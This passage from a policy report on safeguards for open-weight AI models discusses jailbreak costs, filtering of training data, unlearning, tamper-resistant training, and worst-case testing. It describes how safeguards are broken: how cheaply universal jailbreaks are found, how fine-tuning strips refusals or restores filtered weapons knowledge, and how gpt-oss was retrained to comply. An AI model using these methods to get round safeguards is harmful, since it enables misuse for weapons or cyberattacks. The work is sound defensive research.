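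Both can be right. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits in each attempt. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with one model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best American score. An attacker who can't get the best closed models without safeguards is more affected by how GLM-5.3 compares with the tools already available. On a harder set of 100 tasks, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never did. GLM-5.3 was therefore a clear advance for people who rely on open weights, even though it trailed the best closed models.

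### Closed models that break cheaply

Private weights don't guarantee strong safeguards. FAR.AI attacked four closed models under the same conditions and measured how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automated toolkit that combined known kinds of attack and sent several hundred thousand prompts.

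The cost of finding a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models. Finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for these two models. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one for either with its methods would probably cost more than $14,000.

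FAR.AI cautions that these figures depend on its toolkit and describe a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The figures also leave out the chance of getting caught, which is higher for someone who sends thousands of suspicious prompts to a closed service than for someone who practises on a private copy.

Evaluators can measure effort in hours as well as dollars. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours to find, against 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Every system he discussed eventually broke, but open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak,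 and Davies credits the improvement in safeguards to developers' engineering work.

Vonk cites Anthropic's estimate that an experienced team could remove GLM-5.3's refusals for about $1,200 of computing, about twenty times what it cost to break Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's test. The two figures measure different things, and cheaper methods also worked on GLM-5.3. Still, on the day of the test, jailbreaking a closed model could have been an easier way to get harmful answers than altering an open one. The models differ more afterwards, because xAI can block the jailbreak for everyone, while an altered copy of GLM-5.3 can be passed on to people who spend nothing. Vonk reports that modified versions were online within days.

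FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. Because the standard is based on what peers do, the choice of peers matters. The leading developers have shown that much stronger protection is possible. An open-weight developer could fairly object to a standard that Google and xAI don't meet, but the poor results of those two closed developers aren't evidence that the public needs less protection.

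### A formula for the remaining risk

Refusal rates, dollars and hours can't simply be added together. A common scale has to measure what all of them are meant to reduce, which is the harm that people are likely to do with the model despite its safeguards. For each type of attacker, that depends on three things:

- *a*, the chance that someone of this type tries to misuse the model within a given period;
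- *d*, the chance that they defeat the safeguard with the effort they can afford;
- *h*, the harm they add if they succeed, beyond what they could have done without the model.

Multiplying the three gives the expected harm from one type of attacker, and adding up the types gives the residual risk:

R = a₁d₁h₁ + a₂d₂h₂ + a₃d₃h₃ + …

If many people of one type are likely to try, *a* should be the expected number of attempts instead of a chance.

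The value of *d* depends on the attacker's effort. With FAR.AI's toolkit, an attacker with $100 would probably have defeated Grok 4.5's safeguards and failed against Fable 5's. Effort also includes skill, time and access to the weights, so a single refusal rate can't describe how well safeguards hold against every attacker.

Capability tests are relevant to *h*, but *h* also depends on which models an attacker can already get to comply. If a poorly defended closed model offers the same help, publishing an equally capable open-weight model adds less harm. That argument weakens once the closed developer fixes its safeguards, because attackers can still use the open copies.

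No test described here measures *a*, and estimates of it will be rough. The formula is still useful without exact values because evaluators who use it have to state which attackers a test covers and what the test leaves out.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer could offer a model only as a service with a server-side classifier, or publish its weights and rely on refusals, a model-level safeguard. The numbers below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units. The casual user has one evening, the small group has a few weeks and several thousand dollars, and the state programme has specialists who could do most of the work without the model.

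| Attacker | Chance of an attempt in a year (*a*) | Added harm (*h*) | Chance of defeating the classifier | Risk with the classifier | Chance of defeating the refusals | Risk with the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 80% | 10 | 5% | 0.4 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Small group | 10% | 1,000 | 8% | 8.0 | 90% | 90.0 |
| State programme | 20% | 20 | 50% | 2.0 | 100% | 4.0 |
| Total | | | | 10.4 | | 94.8 |

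The small group accounts for nearly all of the difference. Its risk with the classifier is 10% × 8% × 1,000, or 8 units. With the refusals, it is 10% × 90% × 1,000, or 90 units, because the group has the time and skill to alter the weights.

Suppose an evaluator tests the refusals only with prompts, finds that 10% of attempts succeed, and applies this figure to all three attackers. The estimated risk with the refusals is then 0.8 + 10 + 0.4 = 11.2 units. This is close to the classifier's 10.4, so the evaluator might conclude that the two releases are about equally safe. But the estimate is too low by a factor of more than eight, because the evaluator treated all three attackers as casual users.

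Even the total of 94.8 may be too low, because the table treats the attackers as independent. Once one attacker has posted a copy with the refusals removed, the casual user only has to find it. If that raises the casual user's chance of success from 10% to 100%, their share of the risk rises from 0.8 to 8 units and the total rises to 102.

### The test for an equivalent safeguard

Under the example's test, an open-weight developer's substitute is equivalent to the safeguard it replaces if it leaves no more residual risk. The evaluator has to compare the two on the same model, over the same period, and give each attacker the access the release would give them.

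In the example, a substitute for the classifier must bring the risk of the open release down to 10.4 units or less. Better refusals won't be enough if the small group can still remove them. But if the developer makes the model so much less useful for the harmful task that each successful attacker adds only a tenth as much harm, the risk falls from 102 units to 10.2. The substitute then just passes, even with modified copies in circulation, as long as attackers can't restore the missing ability by further training.

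A pass this narrow shouldn't persuade anyone. If the privacy of a downloaded copy made the small group twice as likely to try, the risk would rise from 10.2 to 19.2 units and the substitute would fail. The developer should repeat the calculation with the less favourable values that the evidence allows. If the open-weight developer bears the burden of proof, as employers do in British safety law, it hasn't met that burden when its substitute passes only on hopeful assumptions.

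The test applies only where the benchmark calls for the original safeguard, which it may not do for a weak model.

Adding up expected harm across types of attacker can also hide an increase in the risk of catastrophe. A substitute might prevent thousands of small frauds but make one catastrophic attack somewhat more likely, and still pass because the total is lower. HSE's extra caution in high-consequence cases makes sense here too. The developer should show that the substitute works as well as the original both in total and against the attackers who could do the most damage.

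## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

An open-weight developer can't run a classifier on other people's computers, but it decides what a model learns before anyone downloads it. Filtering the training data is the first candidate for an equivalent safeguard because downloaders can delete a guard model or train away refusals, but they have to supply any knowledge the model never learned, either by training it further or by putting the text in its context. How well filtering protects the public depends on how hard it is to do either.

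### How a filter works

The developer first chooses a subject to filter out. This is difficult in biology, where much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine would also help someone make a weapon. In practice, the developer collects examples of documents it wants to exclude and searches for similar ones.

Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the first search has to use little compute per document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. They then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained too few to raise concern and were included in the training set without further review.

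A keyword search can flag harmless documents, such as a notice that mentions pathogens while asking people to cover their coughs. The developer therefore passes the flagged documents to a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge what a text is about. The classifier should keep the cough notice and remove instructions for creating a pathogen. A stricter setting removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text.

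Finally, the developer trains the model from scratch on the remaining data. It can't filter the data after training the model, so if it discovers a danger late, it has to train the model again. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may also not notice a faulty filter until the end of a long training run.

A classifier that does well on labelled examples can still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested six methods at Anthropic for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate on their test documents. But when they used it to check a smaller classifier's choices, the filter slightly increased the hazardous knowledge of the model trained on the filtered data. They suspect this happened because real training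 documents differed too much from the artificial ones in their test.

The smaller classifier worked better alone. Filtering with it cut the model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on standard tests. Guessing would score 25%, so Chen and colleagues describe this as removing a third of the model's advantage over chance. But the unfiltered model knew little, and they didn't test whether further training would restore what the filter had removed.

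### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One learned from unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. For the "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the final phase to identify and keep flagged documents that were harmless, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 5%. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computing needed to train a model.

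They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no overall loss on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading.

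The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training. They also still lacked the knowledge after the team fine-tuned them on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid the other models' safeguards. This matters because many people fine-tune open-weight models for innocent reasons and could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

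These models were far weaker than the ones developers now release. Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right.

### Teaching the knowledge back

Experts broadly accept that filtering withstands tampering better than the alternatives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes training-data curation as a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign after modification. But the alternatives are very weak, and undoing a filter is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard for less than $100 of computing.

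O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing is not much of an obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think the harder part is obtaining good data, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material could be considerably harder to put together than these fairly harmless stand-ins. However, if one group does this work and publishes the data or the retrained model, everyone else can skip the expense.

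Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment tested filtering on data that is easy to find. They trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, with up to 3 billion parameters and no viral proteins in the training data. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good on others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance for under $80 even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo in much larger models.

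Other experiments suggest that the result for language models depends heavily on what counts as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents, a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, from the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and smaller models needed slightly more. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the style of medical papers, which would not help anyone answer a hard question. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to treat 305 million tokens as a general measure of how much retraining a filter can withstand.

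Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened the filter by periodically using some of the removed documents during training to push the model away from predicting medical text well. This raised the amount of text needed to undo the safeguard about twentyfold in the largest model, to 2.1 million tokens. That is still a small amount of text, but the advantage over filtering alone grew with model size.

A filter's effect before any tampering also seems to grow with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole documents left the largest model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing. Removing only the medical words and phrases left it as good as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth.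 In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) saw the effect grow up to 5 billion parameters in tests covering virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest that small models learn mostly general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models gain more from specialised documents and so lose more when those are missing.

None of these follow-ups used a model larger than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, so the favourable trend may not continue in models a hundred times the size.

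Missed documents can greatly weaken filtering. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, the filtered models did as well on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training. They had better results with a model that stores each sensitive subject in a separate part of the network, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. Rathi and Radford found that a developer can also make up for a poor classifier by setting it to remove more text, though this also removes more harmless text.

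### Putting the knowledge in front of the model

Someone who wants help from a filtered model may not need to retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well because they could use facts from the abstracts that they hadn't learned in training. A filtered model connected to a search engine might therefore find much of the information the developer removed.

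O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the model adds little, because a person who can search for the text can read it without help. That is persuasive when the abstract answers the question, but less so for a long project in which a strong model reads many papers, reconciles them and works out why an experiment failed. A novice can't do that work alone, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to show how much of it a filtered model could do.

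A server-side classifier doesn't have this weakness because it checks both the text the user pastes in and the model's answer, wherever the knowledge came from. O'Brien and colleagues got some of the same protection by adding a safeguard after training that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics. But none of their models, with or without that safeguard, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

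### What a filter can and can't remove

Filtering works best on knowledge that comes from a recognisable body of documents. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole scientific or engineering field is a more durable safeguard than removing a niche topic within it. But a broad filter also removes more harmless text, which can make the model less useful. In an experiment with Wikipedia, for example, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak filter that removes only biology articles with a strict one that also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

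Standard tests may not reveal everything a model loses through filtering. A vaccine researcher might notice gaps that a school biology exam wouldn't reveal. A closed developer can exempt that researcher from its classifiers, but a filtered model lacks the same knowledge for everyone who downloads it.

Removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents does less damage to related knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's tests, it reduced medical ability just as much but did less harm to knowledge of biology. Their filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and roughly as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

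But a model trained on filtered data may still answer questions about the missing subject, and answer them wrongly. One such model's response to a user stated that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A developer would want the model to decline these questions. Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data, which had been in doubt. After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

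Filtering has been much less successful at changing a model's attitudes than at removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments in which other researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text, then trained the models to be safe. Some of these models were easier to trick than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can limit the help a model gives with weapons but can't replace refusal training for harassment or fraud.

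### What developers do

Most leading developers do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but they publish too little about it to set a clear standard. OpenAI says in its gpt-oss documentation that it filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Casper and colleagues cite a study that found this filtering ineffective. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do this kind of work, "and who knows if they do it".

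Practice is clearer among developers of specialised biological models, who usually publish their weights. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, which models genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. An open-weight developer in this field that didn't filter would be doing less than its peers, even though the safeguard is easy to reverse.

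Developers of general-purpose models are not as far along. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, a startup that publishes the weights of its own models, calls curating data to keep out dangerous specialised knowledge "an active research question rather than an established solution". Since filtering costs little, it is reasonable to expect a developer to do it and publish the results, but not to assume that it makes a dangerous model safe to release.

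### Could filtering replace a classifier?

For biology, filtering could provide much of the protection against casual users that a server-side classifier does. A jailbreak can't extract facts the model never learned, and someone with only an evening to spend is unlikely to assemble a specialist dataset to retrain the model. A thorough filter might even stop such users more effectively than a classifier, which they could bypass with a trick they found online. This advantage disappears once somebody posts a retrained copy that is as easy to use as the original.

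A small group with a few weeks and several thousand dollars is harder for filtering to stop. It can afford the computing, so the public's protection is the difficulty of finding the data and the expertise to use it. The group can also skip retraining and give the model papers to draw on. In the worked example above, a substitute had to reduce the added harm per successful attacker to about a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Nobody has shown that filtering does this. A score at chance on WMDP-Bio shows that the model lacks certain facts, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure the ability to cause harm.

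Filtering is therefore plausibly equivalent to a classifier for a model that would mainly help by recalling facts. It is not yet equivalent for models that can plan and troubleshoot laboratory work using documents, and classifiers matter most for those models.

The case for filtering is weaker still for cyber. Roland and colleagues filtered out cybersecurity papers, and their models got worse at predicting such papers. But they kept general programming code in the training data and didn't test whether the models could hack. An attacker may not need a model that remembers security papers. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw to work from, and GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from fixes that were already public. In both cases, the specific knowledge was available at the time of the attack, and the exploits relied on the model's skill at reading, writing and testing code.

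A developer can't filter out that skill without ruining the model for programmers, who are among its main users. Defenders need the skill too. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defence. Even if a developer could separate the offensive skills from the defensive ones, an attacker could easily find material to retrain the model, since security researchers routinely publish detailed accounts of past flaws so that others can avoid them.

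## Training models to resist modification

A developer that can't leave a dangerous skill out of a model can still try to make the model's safeguards harder to remove. Tamper-resistant training changes the weights before release so that fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes is slow or ruins the model. Developers can apply it without repeating the main training run, and can use it to protect refusals as well as gaps in knowledge. If it worked well enough, an open-weight developer could rely on refusals even against people with the time and skill to retrain the model.

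The training also has to leave the model open to ordinary fine-tuning. Many people choose open weights because they want to adapt a model to their own work, as a hospital might with its own records. Some researchers drop this requirement. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a way to alter a model so that it runs almost as efficiently as usual but is unstable or expensive to train. This would stop the hospital as well as the attacker, so people could run the model privately but would lose much of their freedom to change it.

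### Unlearning

The simplest method is unlearning. The developer trains a finished model a little more so that it does badly on a chosen subject but as well as before on everything else. Several unlearning techniques, including a widely tested one called RMU, scramble the model's internal activity when it processes text on that subject.

Unlearning takes less compute than filtering the training data and retraining, but it mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment where fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which recovery rates exceeded 88% for leading methods. An unlearned model seems to need only a little fine-tuning to recover what a filtered model would have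 to learn from scratch.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make unlearning last by repeatedly attacking the model during training. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. An inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.) An outer loop then measures how much the attack achieved and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. The developer repeats this 750 times with different attacks.

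In symbols, the outer loop looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[ T(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · K(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and T measures how far that attack succeeded. E is the average over the attacks in the training collection. K measures the loss of useful abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. The developer wants a model that stays safe after someone tries to make it dangerous and is still useful if nobody does. A model with no abilities can't be misused, so without K the best solution would be to fill the weights with noise.

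The choice of T matters a great deal. Earlier work rewarded the defender for increasing the attacker's errors on dangerous text. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this made the errors rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. They got better results by rewarding the defender for making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about what came next in a dangerous text. This eventually held back the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

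Simulating attacks makes the training computationally intensive because each outer step contains a small training run. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with image models, each pass of tamper-resistance training used about four times the computing resources of a pass of ordinary protective training.

TAR's developers tested it on Llama 3 8B, which answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions in the WMDP test correctly before any safeguard. After a range of fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, models treated with RMU returned to 64.9% on average, while TAR models reached only 35.2%, about ten points above chance. TAR did less to protect refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR models, compared with 72.5% for models given ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of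 10.6 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the version with these results claims only hundreds.

### When other researchers repeated the tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model five times each, using its developers' own code and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The original results fell within the range they found, but each attack's most successful run raised the WMDP score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so the average outcome is a poor measure of security.

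The tests had also overstated how much the model had forgotten. An early TAR model scored at chance on the biosecurity questions in their standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues used the chat format the model was built for. TAR's developers released a new version that didn't have this problem, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also complied with more harmful requests on subjects other than biology, perhaps because the new training had damaged its ability to refuse.

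Later tests covered more methods. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted how many steps of fine-tuning it took to bring protected models above 60% on the same biosecurity test. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights:

| Safeguard | Steps at a moderate learning rate | Steps at a higher learning rate |
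|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 30 | 23 |
| TAR (simulated attacks) | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data (*Deep Ignorance*) | Not reached after 510 | 126 |

TAR made the attack three to seven times as long, which is a real improvement, but the attack was still very short. TAR held for 510 steps at the lowest learning rate tested, but an attacker has no reason to choose that rate. Filtering did best, although it was tested on a different model from the rest, so the comparison isn't exact. The filtered model withstood 126 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 it withstood in its developers' own experiment. Step counts depend heavily on the attacker's data and settings, so a developer that quotes one without describing the attack tells the public little.

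Newer methods may do better. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that its unlearning method withstands fine-tuning for ten passes over the attacker's data, and that an attack tailored to it did worse than a standard one. But TAR's developers had also tested their method against dozens of attacks, so other people should try to break RepSelect before anyone relies on it.

### Why attackers can outlast the defence

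*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fifteen defences and found that all share the weakness of assuming a limited attacker, for example one who trains for a short time or changes the weights only slightly. The developer has to choose those assumptions before release, while the attacker can see the finished weights and then decide to train for longer. The developer can't solve this by training for longer too, because the attacker always decides how long to train after the developer has finished.

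They tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using an attack of up to 3,375 steps that they didn't tailor to any defence. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to someone making a harmful request. In all 72 runs, the protected model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528.

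One combination held, with the defence VAA keeping the model Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout. But the protected Zephyr was much less capable to begin with, scoring 0.425 on general tests against 0.664 for the ordinary version. The attack also lasted only three epochs of training, and Zloczower and colleagues don't know whether VAA would survive a longer one.

Some developers of these defences accept that an attacker will make the model compliant, so they try to ensure that the attack also makes it useless. This is sensible because a model that complies with every request but can't reason is little help to a criminal. The approach worked only partly in these tests. With one such defence, CTRAP, Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its general score fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

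Rosati and colleagues developed a method that leaves a model's answers almost unchanged but makes fine-tuning fail at every learning rate they tried. They then proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. The attacker has to enlarge the model, but the extra resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, but not every possible defence. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, or starting the defence during the main training run. They also consider it possible that no method applied after that run can make some kinds of knowledge inaccessible.

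### TamperBench

Until recently, defences were hard to compare because each team chose its own attacks and measures. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to the same nine kinds of tampering. Some were malicious, such as fine-tuning on harmful examples, and others imitated a customer adapting the model for harmless work. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes attacks that badly damage the model's general abilities.

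At least one attack raised each model's harmfulness above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had specially protected. TAR was the most resistant of these, reaching about 0.76 under the worst attack, compared with 0.88 for the unprotected model. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the unprotected model scored about 45%. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but TAR still scored only 24% after Hossain and colleagues corrected for this. A developer that released this version would give up nearly half of the model's measured ability for a modest gain in safety.

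The size of that gain depends on how the answers are graded. With a second automated grader, TAR's average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 without protection. That is a much larger difference, though some of it may come from TAR giving worse answers to everything.

A method called CRL kept the model useful but did almost nothing against malicious attacks, after which average harmfulness was 0.85 with or without CRL. When the fine-tuning was benign, CRL reduced average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26.

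Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied them to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Larger models seem no safer. In a preliminary test, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 under an attack that brought the 8B version to 0.83. However, TamperBench focuses on refusals, so its results shouldn't be used to judge filtering.

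Even nine kinds of tampering don't cover everything. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that measuring resistance to fine-tuning is not enough, because people who host a model can also manipulate it without training, using fewer resources. Another framework, *TamperTest*, tracks a model throughout an attack and combines the results into a single score, which should make it harder for a developer to stop the test when the results look good.

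### What it costs to remove a safeguard

Casper and colleagues judge that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning in independent tests, although their developers often report thousands or tens of thousands. They warn that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Withstanding ten times as many steps could therefore do little to deter an attacker.

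Estimates of what these attacks cost are rough but consistently low. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the computing cost of the 10,000-step attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models at about $200, and another estimate was under $100. Each step costs more on a larger model, but Anthropic estimated the cost of removing the ordinary refusals of GLM-5.3, a far larger model, at only about $1,200.

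The cost of removing a safeguard also falls over time. According to the forum post, hardware improvements alone make computing about 1.4 times cheaper each year, and better algorithms could raise that to 4.2 times. For removal to still cost $10,000 in three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 today at the slower rate or about $700,000 at the faster one, which is roughly 135 or 3,500 times the post's $200 estimate. The higher figure assumes that removing safeguards gets cheaper as fast as training does, which may be wrong.

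The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch also limits how much any safeguard can add, because nobody would pay more than that to repair a protected model. The post estimates that Evo 2, the genome model, cost about $10 million to train, and that at the faster rate even a perfect safeguard on it would be only a modest financial barrier after about five years. The limit is much higher for a frontier language model, which costs far more to train.

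### How much cost would be enough?

Server-side classifiers also work by raising an attacker's costs. In FAR.AI's test, a universal jailbreak cost an estimated sum of more than $14,000 for the two best-defended models. An open-weight model whose safeguards also cost $14,000 to remove would still be less safe, because its developer can't ban the attacker or undo the change.

Attackers can also use copies that other people have altered. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Many of these people probably have no interest in weapons and simply dislike refusals. To protect the public, removing safeguards therefore has to cost more than anyone willing to share the result would spend. A lower cost may be enough for specialised weapons knowledge, since fewer people have an innocent reason to restore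 it and the right training data is harder to find.

In the earlier worked example, tamper-resistant refusals could adequately replace the classifier only if the small group's chance of removing them fell from 90% to below 6% and no altered copy appeared online. If one did appear, casual users and the state programme alone would account for 12 units of risk, more than the 10.4 that the classifier leaves in total. No defence in TamperBench comes close to meeting this standard against a small group with several thousand dollars. A state can afford any of the sums above, so the price of removing the refusals hardly matters to it.

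A developer could make a narrower claim and have someone check it. Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable rating for a model might certify that independent experts with $10,000 of computing and a month to work failed to restore a particular ability without ruining the model. Regulators could then compare the rating with the resources of the attackers they worry about, and let it expire as computing gets cheaper.

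Tamper-resistant training is already more promising when fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident. When customers fine-tune a closed model, Anthropic checks whether the result still refuses as it should, but nobody has to check a model that a company has downloaded and adapted. Hossain and colleagues imitated a mild version of this problem with attacks of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster for these conditions, it reduced the resulting harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. An open-weight developer could add such a defence where it works, and publish the refusal tests so that companies can check their versions before using them.

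## Testing the modified model before release, and judging marginal risk

A developer that can't stop people from removing a model's safeguards can at least find out how dangerous the model would be without them. In worst-case testing, the developer takes a copy of its model before release, removes the refusals, trains it to be as good as possible at harmful tasks, and measures what it can do. If even the modified model is too weak to help much with a weapon or a serious cyberattack, it matters far less that anyone who downloads the weights can modify them too.

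Worst-case testing doesn't block attackers, so it can replace a classifier only for models that pass. The developer assumes that every attacker defeats the safeguards, which sets *d* to 100% in the formula for residual risk, and checks whether the added harm *h* is still small enough to accept. The hypothetical model in the worked example would fail. With *d* at 100% for all three attackers, its risk is 8 + 100 + 4, or 112 units, compared with 10.4 with the classifier. When a model fails, the test protects the public only if the developer keeps the weights private.

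### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety testing, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated misuse by how often the released version refused unsafe requests. This measure can be very misleading. On one of their tests, which asks for long answers about the five stages of making and using a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, it beat the expert score of about 20%.

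OpenAI's researchers assumed a strong attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it worse at general science questions.

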